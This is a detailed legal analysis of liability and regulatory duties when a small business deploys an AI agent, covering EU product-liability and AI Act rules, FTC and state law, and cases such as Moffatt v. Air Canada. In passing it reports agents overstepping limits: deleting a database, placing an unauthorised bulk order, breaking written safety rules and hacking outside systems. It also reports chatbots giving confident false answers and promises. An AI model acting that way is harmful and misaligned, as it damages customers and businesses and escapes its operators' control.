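A manufacturer is any person or company that develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on it. This includes someone who develops a product for their own use.

| Party | Can the cyclist claim from it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Application provider | Yes, as the manufacturer of the agent |
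| Model developer | Yes, if its model is a defective component that made the agent defective |
| Importer or authorised representative in the EU | Yes, if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Business that substantially modified the agent without the manufacturer's consent and then supplied it or put it into service | Yes, as a manufacturer, unless the defect lies in a part it did not change |
| Founder who built the agent herself for use in her shop | Probably, as a manufacturer who put it into service |
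| Founder who subscribes to a finished agent | Normally not |

A founder who builds her own agent may count as its manufacturer, even if she only spent a weekend connecting a model to her inbox and doesn't think of herself as one. A founder who subscribes to an agent could also be treated as its manufacturer if she gives it her shop's name and logo, since a claimant could argue that she presented herself as its maker. She could reply that the provider had already placed the agent on the market and that she only used it. That defence would probably succeed, because a manufacturer is exempt if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Choosing settings that the provider offers should not make her a manufacturer either, because the provider has consented to those changes.

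If several parties are liable, the cyclist can claim the whole amount from any of them. But he may have trouble finding a liable party in Europe, because an American company that sells subscriptions directly over the internet may have no importer. The directive's other fallback is the company that warehouses and ships the goods, and software has no such company.

The brakes are a separate product, and the shop is normally only their distributor. It is not liable for them under the directive if it names its supplier, or a responsible company in the EU, within a month of the customer's request. But if the founder buys brakes directly from a factory in Taiwan and sells them in the EU, she is the importer and is liable for any defect in them, even if she was not careless.

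#### How the cyclist proves his case

The cyclist still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The directive makes this easier. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for technical questions. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The provider can also request evidence from the cyclist, possibly including the bicycle.

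A court must presume that the agent was defective if the provider fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm (such rules could include parts of the EU AI Act), or if the agent obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If the agent was defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of injury, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

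A further presumption applies in complicated cases. If the cyclist faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or the causal link despite the disclosure, he needs to show only that it is likely. The recitals give the example of claims that would require a victim to explain the inner workings of an AI system, and add that he need not explain the system's characteristics to show this difficulty. The provider can rebut all these presumptions.

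The provider's remaining defences are fairly weak. It can avoid liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but developers have known for years that language models produce confident, wrong instructions. A manufacturer can also normally avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the product left its hands, but not if the cause was software or an update under its control. The provider can't use its contract terms to limit what it owes the cyclist. He has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and whom to sue, and his right usually expires ten years after the product went on the market.

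#### Transposition and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Their laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive, apart from a few options such as removing the scientific-knowledge defence for some products. If a state is late, the cyclist can't normally rely on the directive against a private company. He would have to use the existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

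None of this helps him with a negligence claim against a founder who merely used the agent. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims through rules on disclosure and presumed causation, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. He therefore has to rely on ordinary national law to prove that the founder was careless.

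### Why founders can rarely claim under the directive

The directive compensates only human beings, so the founder's company can't bring a claim under it. A sole trader can, but not for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A recital extends this exclusion to data used for work, even if it is also used for other purposes.

Suppose a sole trader keeps her family photographs and her customer list on the same laptop, and a defective agent wipes both. She can claim for the photographs if she has suffered a financial loss and has no copy she can restore for free, but she can't claim for the customer list. If the fault also destroyed the laptop, she could claim for that, because the law covers physical property used for both personal and business purposes.

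The stated aim of the exclusions is to protect people rather than businesses and, for data, to avoid too many lawsuits. This makes some sense, since a large company can bargain with its suppliers over who bears a loss. A one-person business has no more bargaining power than a consumer, but the directive treats it like any other business and, if it makes software, like any other manufacturer.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes one concession to small software makers. Suppose a founder sells a route-planning program to a company that builds it into an electric bicycle, and a defect in the program injures a rider. The rider can claim from either the founder or the bicycle company. If the company pays, it can normally recover the money from the founder, but the two can agree in advance that it won't. This waiver is available only if the founder was a micro or small enterprise when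 she put the software on the market (small means fewer than 50 staff, with a financial limit as well), and it never limits what she owes the rider.

This does not help a founder who builds an agent on a large developer's model, because she is the manufacturer of the finished product. She pays the victim and has to seek reimbursement from the model developer under national law and whatever contract she has accepted.

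### Product liability in the United States and England

In the United States, state law governs product liability, and it is uncertain whether software counts as a product. The American Law Institute's restatement on product liability defines a product as tangible personal property and other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

American courts have also separated products from ideas. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which pilots use much like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, a company that offered AI companions,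 but only insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

The cyclist should therefore base his claim on how the agent works. In a design defect claim, many states require him to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. An agent that quotes the manufacturer's manual or declines to answer safety-critical questions is a plausible, inexpensive alternative. Some courts instead consider, at least in some cases, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

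He could also claim for failure to warn, if the provider knew that its agent gave unreliable technical instructions and didn't say so. But the provider deals with the shop, not with him. If the provider clearly told the founder not to use the agent for safety advice, and could reasonably rely on her to comply, that warning may protect it. The warning would also be damaging evidence against her in the negligence claim.

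Model developers can also invoke the component parts doctrine. A company that sells a sound component is not liable merely because someone else built it into a dangerous product. The company is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the company was substantially involved in integrating it and so made the product defective. A developer would argue that a general-purpose model is like steel, whose supplier is not liable for a badly designed ladder. The comparison is weaker if the model gave the wrong instructions because of its training, or if the developer's engineers helped the provider build the agent.

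Product liability seldom applies to a founder who only uses an agent, because she doesn't sell it. If she sells an agent to other shops, she may be strictly liable for injuries it causes in states where courts accept that software is a product. American retailers are often strictly liable for defects in the physical goods they sell, even if they can name the manufacturer. The EU's rule for distributors is less harsh.

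English product liability law still follows the 1985 directive, through the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act covers goods and electricity, but probably not software supplied without a physical object. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to English law, began a review of these rules in 2025. In a discussion paper on AI the same year, it considered whether autonomous systems might leave "liability gaps", where someone suffers harm and no person is liable. It mentioned legal personality for AI systems as a possible response but did not recommend it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is more confident that judges can adapt the existing law. It may well be right about the cyclist, who has a workable negligence claim, but the Law Commission's concern is more relevant to the founder's database.

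### Why the deleted database is harder

When the agent deleted the order database, the founder's company lost three weeks of records, but nobody was hurt and no machine broke. The company must pay to rebuild the records from emails and payment receipts, and refund customers whose orders it can't trace. It will also lose some sales in the meantime.

A 1973 English case, *Spartan Steel v Martin*, shows how finely courts apply the economic loss rule. A contractor carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory's furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 in lost profit on four further batches that it could not melt while the power was off, because that loss did not follow from damage to its property.

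American courts apply similar rules, which vary by state. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a shipping case, the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable in tort when a defective product damages only itself. It reasoned that commercial buyers can deal with such losses by contract. Courts also worry about unlimited liability. A power cut can stop a whole town's businesses, and a bad update to a popular AI model could disrupt hundreds of thousands of firms at once.

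The founder would argue that she has lost property, since her database was separate from the agent that deleted it. Courts have not settled whether data counts as property. In 2003 a California appeals court held that a business that lost its database through human error during an update had suffered no "direct physical loss" under its insurance policy. The case concerned insurance rather than tort, but a judge could easily reason the same way in a tort case. In England, the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither of the two traditional categories. The Act leaves courts to decide which things qualify, and it is doubtful that ordinary business records do, because anyone can copy them.

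The economic loss rule has exceptions. English law allows a claim against someone who has assumed responsibility towards the claimant, as a professional adviser does. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), California's Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a builder for business it lost when he finished work on its premises late, although only the landlord had hired him. The work was meant for that particular restaurant, and the builder could foresee that a delay would hurt it. A model developer with millions of users has no such relationship with one bicycle shop. If she could prove fault, the founder would do better in France, which has no general economic loss rule.

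She had given the agent permission to delete records, had not required it to ask first and had not made a backup for three weeks. A court could reduce her damages for each of these, or decide that she caused the loss herself. Her best evidence against the provider is the missing confirmation step, since she could argue that any competent product asks before it deletes an entire database.

| | The cyclist's injury | The deleted database |
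|---|---|---|
| Type of loss | Bodily injury, which tort law protects most strongly | Business data and lost income |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers the injury | Excludes professional data |
| Negligence in England and the United States | Available against the shop and possibly the companies behind the agent | The economic loss rule is a serious obstacle |
| Victim's own fault | Perhaps he ignored a slack lever | Broad permissions and an old backup |
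| Contract | A contract with the shop only | A contract with the application provider, on the provider's terms |

The founder's realistic claim is therefore in contract, against the application provider. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *AI liability* that the UKJT also expects contract to be the main way of allocating losses from AI in England. Her customers are better placed than she is, because those who paid for goods that never arrived can claim from the shop under their contracts, whatever happened to the records.

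### Bills in the US Congress

The AI LEAD Act, a US bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would considerably improve the founder's position. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. The section on liability refers to harm to a "business or consumer", so the founder would be covered, unlike in the EU. Contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to her would also be unenforceable.

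Under the bill, a deployer would normally be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the real developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a court could make the deployer pay instead, even if the deployer did nothing wrong. The deployer could then seek the money from the developer, but would probably recover little if the developer is bankrupt. A founder who chose a cheap agent from an obscure start-up would therefore take on a good deal of risk.

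The bill does not seem close to becoming law. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, shows no step after the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Newer proposals are narrower or less developed. After AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, Hawley announced a bill to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The bill, which he introduced with Senator Chris Murphy, covers hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so an owner who was merely inattentive should not be liable under the bill. At a Senate hearing on the subject, the law professor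 Paul Ohm went further and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

Another Senate draft could remove some existing protection. It would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Whether it would override AB 316 would depend on the final wording, since AB 316 governs defences in ordinary lawsuits rather than how anyone builds or sells AI.

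## Regulatory duties of a small business that deploys an agent

Regulators can act against the bicycle-parts shop even if no customer sues. The European Union's AI Act gives businesses duties based on their role and what they use AI for. The United States has no general AI statute, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, relies on a 1938 ban on deceptive business practices. Several states also have their own AI laws. Few of these rules fully exempt small businesses.

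### Provider or deployer in the EU

Under the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), a provider is anyone who develops or commissions an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. The Act also covers businesses outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so it can apply to a shop in Leeds whose agent writes to customers in France.

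A founder who subscribes to a finished agent is a deployer. If she builds an agent for her own shop, she is also its provider, because putting a system into service includes using it yourself. Putting the shop's name on a finished agent probably doesn't make her a provider, since she neither developed nor commissioned it.

The rules are stricter for high-risk uses, which include employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

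- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

None of the shop's current tasks is high-risk. But suppose the founder asks her customer-service agent to rank sixty applicants for a mechanic's job. A regulator could say that she had changed the agent's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. She would then need a risk-management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The company that made the agent would have to give her information to help her meet these requirements, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, for example in its terms.

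She would be much safer with a product sold for recruitment, because its maker would be the provider. She would still have a deployer's duties under Article 26. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) describes two of them: following the provider's instructions, and assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In a one-person business, she has to do all the oversight herself. She must also keep the logs she controls for at least six months and tell applicants that she is using the system. If she has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, she must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities.

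### Disclosure, dates and relief for small firms

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design agents that deal directly with people so that those people can tell they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A founder who only subscribes to an agent does not have this duty. Article 50 gives deployers separate duties about deepfakes, emotion recognition and some published text, but none of these applies to an email about a late parcel. If the founder removes the AI label and has the agent sign its emails "Emma, customer care", she could still break EU rules on misleading commercial practices.

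*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns against calling this a general delay, because the amendments postponed only some duties and added two bans. The law firm Cobalt makes a similar point about Article 50, which has applied since August.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff and others who run the AI for the business | Providers and deployers | February 2025, in a softer form since 27 July 2026 |
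| Let people know that they are dealing with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery | Mainly providers | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

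The amendments give small firms some relief, mostly from paperwork. Businesses must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, whereas previously they had to ensure that staff understood it well enough. The European Union says in a recital that the stricter duty particularly burdened smaller enterprises. All small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems can now also set up a simplified quality-management system, an option previously limited to those with fewer than ten staff.

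The Act also limits fines for small firms. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower. A founder with a turnover of €200,000 therefore risks a fine of at most €6,000. Small firms still have to oversee high-risk systems and follow the disclosure rules.

EU data-protection law also applies, because the deleted order database contained customers' personal data. The law treats accidental loss of such data as a breach. The shop must record the breach and, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, normally report it to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. British law has the same rule. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the Competition and Markets Authority can fine businesses that mislead consumers up to £300,000 or 10% of turnover,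 whichever is higher. The founder's company could therefore in theory owe more than it earns in a year.

### How the FTC Act covers what an agent tells customers

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A statement or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. If a bicycle shop's agent tells customers that a brake pad fits their bicycles when it doesn't, the shop has made a false sales claim, even if the founder never saw the message.

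The FTC is unlikely to pursue a business over one wrong answer from its agent, but it might if the agent repeated that answer to 5,000 customers. The FTC usually can't fine a business for a first deception under Section 5. Instead it seeks an order against the conduct, and each later violation of that order can cost the business more than $50,000.

The founder's company does not fully protect her from FTC action. Courts let the FTC obtain an order against an individual who took part in a company's deception or had authority to control it, and a sole director almost always has that authority. To recover money from her personally, the FTC normally must also show that she knew about the deception or recklessly ignored it.

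### Ferguson's remarks and the line between Rytr and DoNotPay

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to describing AI agents as independent actors with wills of their own. He argued that audit trails showed some systems had followed instructions, even though AI companies had said those systems broke loose. According to Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, he said the man "who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences.

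Ferguson was responding to a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked a government website. Hennis argues that the same reasoning applies to any business whose staff instruct an agent. The argument seems right, and it would also cover a solo founder.

The hammer comparison works less well when an agent does something other than what it was told, as with the order for 1,000 brake sets. Brinsa (2026) raises this problem in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, citing the deletion at PocketOS, a small software company whose agent broke its written safety rules. He argues that people were still responsible because they had given the agent the access it used. But this reasoning does not always make the founder responsible, since a provider may have designed its product to act without confirmation.

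Two earlier cases show more precisely where Ferguson draws the line. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews, and in 2024 the FTC banned it from offering that service. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, under his leadership, the agency withdrew the ban. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a supplier can be liable for deception by its customers:

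- it gives them deceptive marketing material;
- its product is inherently deceptive; or
- it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The complaint against Rytr fitted none of these and didn't allege that anyone had published a false review. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that, under the theory behind the case, makers of pencils and printers would also be liable.

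He supported the case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle. A founder who advertises "expert fitting advice from our AI mechanic" without testing it would make a similar mistake.

The Rytr decision mainly protects application providers. A founder who sells an agent to other shops, for example, would not be liable merely because one of them misused it. Neither case concerned false statements that a business's own agent made to its customers. Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, counted at least 13 FTC actions on AI between September 2024 and August 2026, all about deceptive marketing. The ordinary test for deception should also cover an agent's statements, but the FTC has not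 yet brought such a case.

New federal rules seem unlikely for now. In January 2026 the head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). Koenig's *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (2026) reports that FTC Chair Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the agency shouldn't be a general AI regulator. The agency has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

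State attorneys general can also act under their own consumer-protection laws, which are often broader. MLex (2026) reports that fifteen of them asked OpenAI to preserve documents after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. Many state laws also let customers sue, which the FTC Act does not.

### State AI laws and their size thresholds

Utah's AI law, as amended in 2025, applies to businesses of any size that sell to consumers. If a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI, the business must answer truthfully. In some high-risk conversations, members of licensed professions must disclose the use of AI even if the customer doesn't ask. A business can't defend itself against a consumer-protection claim by arguing that the AI made the statement. California has a similar bar on blaming the software for harm.

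Since 2025, Maine has required businesses to disclose when a consumer is talking to AI, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). California's older bot law is narrower. It forbids using a bot to sell something to people in California only if the seller intends to deceive them about what they are talking to. A plain label in the chat window should satisfy both laws.

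Colorado passed the broadest state AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Engine, which lobbies for startups, the new version relies on notice and disclosure and drops the earlier duty of care, risk-management programs and impact assessments. It takes effect in January 2027, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The 2024 law would have excused many deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from risk-management programs and impact assessments, so the change helps larger firms more than solo founders. Connecticut's new law mostly concerns developers of the most advanced models, chatbots and the safety of young people, and probably imposes few duties on a business such as a parts shop.

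From January 2027, California's privacy rules on automated decisions will cover significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, by businesses that meet any one of three tests: having revenue above about $26.6 million; buying, selling or sharing the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households; or earning at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. A solo founder is unlikely to meet the revenue test, but a one-person website with many visitors could meet the second, because sharing includes passing data to advertisers for targeted advertising.

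Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists several failed bills that would have affected small deployers more directly. A Massachusetts bill would have given a conversation with a business's chatbot the same legal force as one with its employee or agent, which would have settled much of the argument over whether the shop is bound by its refund promise. An Illinois bill would have required businesses that use AI to communicate with consumers to make a human available during ordinary business hours, so a founder working alone would have had to be available throughout those hours.

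Congress has not replaced these state laws with a national rule. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025, as did an attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal those laws, so a founder has to keep following a state's law unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

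The FTC has proposed a policy that could add to the conflict between state and federal regulation. AI developers could face deception claims if they change their models' outputs to comply with state law without clearly disclosing the change, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). This would mainly affect the companies that supply the founder's AI.

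### Official guidance on access, approval and logs

Most of these laws include little guidance on how a founder can set up an agent safely. Two US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), offer more practical advice, which is voluntary for private businesses.

The oldest recommendation is least privilege, giving each user only the access a task needs. NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, extends this to software acting for a user. In 2023 CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised developers to restrict the actions AI components can trigger, using safeguards outside the AI if necessary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, recommends documented human oversight and a way to switch the system off. In 2024 CISA, the US National Security Agency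 and partners from four other countries advised organisations that use other companies' AI systems to log inputs, outputs and errors and set up automatic alerts.

One person can do much of this. The founder could give the agent a database key that can edit records but not delete them, and agree on an order cap with the supplier. She could require her own approval for large refunds and bulk changes, which might come up a few times a week. Approving every email would remove most of the benefit of having an agent, and she would probably soon stop reading them properly.

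No FTC rule requires a small business to keep unalterable records of who authorised each of an agent's tasks and with what permissions. Zweifel-Keegan argues that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard under which businesses need such records, but this overstates current law. The records would still help a business owner if a regulator or supplier asked what she had told the agent to do. Logs are easy to collect, and she could send a copy to a storage account that the agent can't change. Reading them takes time, so she could check a sample every week.

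She can't follow the advice to separate duties by having one person request a sensitive action and another approve it, and she can't watch the agent around the clock. Access limits would probably have prevented the brake order and the deleted database, but not the wrong instructions the agent sent to the cyclist.

Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So a founder can't justify giving an agent full access just by showing that other small businesses do the same. A claimant could use the official guidance to show that a cheap, well-known precaution was available.

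Regulators can use guidance in a similar way. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel company argued that it had not known what level of data security the law required. The court rejected that argument, partly because the FTC had published a guidebook advising against several of the practices at issue. Under a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a business that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

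Courts would probably not expect a one-person business to follow every recommendation meant for a bank. But setting a spending limit on an agent costs almost nothing, so being small would be a poor excuse for not having one.

### Should small businesses be exempt?

The main argument for exemptions is that a one-person business needs about as long to read a law as a company with a legal department does. If each state's law took ten hours to read and implement, a founder with customers in twelve states would spend 120 hours, or three working weeks. Engine says lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in the 2026 session, and argues that inconsistency between laws is a bigger problem for startups than any single rule. It also warns that laws letting individuals sue, such as Oregon's new chatbot law, invite bad-faith claims against small companies.

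The case against exemptions is that a customer who follows bad advice is hurt just as badly when the advice comes from a small business. Headcount is also a poor measure of how much harm an automated business can do. One person using AI agents could screen thousands of job applicants and still fall below a 50-employee threshold. An exemption based on headcount would then favour a firm that replaced its staff with agents over a competitor that kept them. Small firms are also more likely to be unable to pay damages, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit and makes rules that apply before harm occurs more important.

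The argument for exempting small businesses is strongest for paperwork, such as formal impact assessments. It is weakest for duties owed directly to customers, such as telling them they are talking to AI, which takes one sentence in a chat window. If lawmakers want a threshold, the number of people an agent affects would be a better measure than the number of employees.

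## What courts and tribunals have decided

Judges have had few chances to decide who is responsible for an AI agent. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a case about an AI shopping assistant, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on the question. The other rulings closest to the bicycle shop's problems involve chatbots, trading programs, hiring software and search summaries.

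### A chatbot's wrong answer about air fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could still apply for the lower fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers could not apply after they had travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay the difference. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

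British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* explains. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as just part of Air Canada's website, and held the airline responsible for everything on it.

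Moffatt won in tort rather than contract, on a claim of negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless, although the airline offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

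The decision does not bind other courts, and its reasoning is brief. The legal scholar Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" and thought the problem "only rather superficially analyzed" (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it isn't clear the chatbot used AI. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not have to consider whether a well-drafted term could have protected the airline.

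### Whether the shop owes the refund

Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the founder can't deny responsibility for her agent's email promising a full refund on a fitted chain, though she doesn't necessarily owe the refund. The agent wrote from the shop's inbox about the shop's own policy, and it doesn't help her that the correct policy was on another page.

Moffatt bought plane tickets because of the wrong answer. The shop's customer bought his chain two months before he wrote in, so the promise can't have led him to buy it. If he has only waited for his money since then, he has lost nothing by believing the promise, and a claim for negligent misrepresentation would fail. If he paid £8 to post the chain back, he could claim the £8 and ask for the chain to be returned, but he couldn't claim its price.

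The customer might do better with a contract claim. English and American courts normally enforce a promise only if the other person gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A refund for someone who has no right to one looks like a gift. The customer could answer that the email asked him to send the chain back first, or that he had complained of a fault and dropped the complaint in exchange for the refund. In most American states he could also argue that he asked for a change to the returns policy and the shop agreed, because the Uniform Commercial Code lets the parties change a contract for the sale of goods without new consideration.

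If the customer had instead asked before buying whether he could return a fitted chain after two months, and the agent had said yes, the case would be very close to *Moffatt* and the shop would probably have to pay. The founder's best defence would be that the customer knew the real policy, perhaps because he had quoted it in his own message. A clear notice in the chat window that only the owner can approve exceptions would also make it harder for the customer to show that he reasonably relied on the answer. None of this affects his statutory rights if the chain was faulty.

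She will probably pay the refund on a single £40 chain. But if the agent has sent the same promise to 200 people, the refunds come to £8,000, and it matters a good deal which of them had already bought from her when they read it.

### The Hangzhou chatbot's promise to pay

A Chinese court seems to have reached the opposite result. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

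The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. Neither side appealed, and Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes the judgment as final. The fullest account is a Chinese newspaper report by Song and Wu (2026), *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, whose title translates roughly as "China's first tort suit over a generative AI hallucination". The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

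- An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't form an intention of its own or serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate such an intention.
- Neither common understanding nor business practice gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The company had never indicated that it would accept what the model generated as binding.

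The Canadian tribunal and the Chinese court both refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person. Their results differ mainly because the two businesses used their software for different purposes. Air Canada put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about the airline. The Chinese company offered a program that writes about almost anything, and its business did not include paying users for wrong answers. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the court refused to attribute the program's promise of payment to the company "under the specific circumstances of this case".

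The bicycle shop's case is much closer to Air Canada, because the founder connected her agent to the inbox to speak to customers for the shop, and shops promise refunds every day. The case would be closer to Liang if a customer had coaxed the agent into promising him £10,000 for a late parcel, because no sensible person would think the shop meant it.

The Hangzhou ruling may matter more to the founder when she is the customer. If a general-purpose assistant promises that its developer will compensate her for any records it deletes, she shouldn't count on enforcing that promise. But if her application provider's support chatbot promises to refund her subscription, she has a claim more like Moffatt's.

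The two decisions differ on how careful a business has to be. Liang also claimed that the wrong information had harmed him. The court classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so he had to prove fault. It expected the company to block illegal content, warn users prominently that answers could be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model before it answers. The court decided that these measures were enough. Liang also had no evidence that he had missed an application or lost money.

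Air Canada offered no such evidence of care. A founder who could show a court her test results and a visible warning would have a stronger case than the airline, although a general warning is a weak excuse if the agent is the only way customers can ask about refunds. CTILS reports that the Hangzhou court also sets a higher standard for professional questions involving personal safety, which require a conspicuous warning at the appropriate time. A small notice on the welcome page would probably not meet that standard for a question about fitting brakes.

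### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

Moffatt and Liang both read what a chatbot wrote to them, but nobody read the order for 1,000 brake sets before the supplier's system accepted it. The closest ruling on that situation is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

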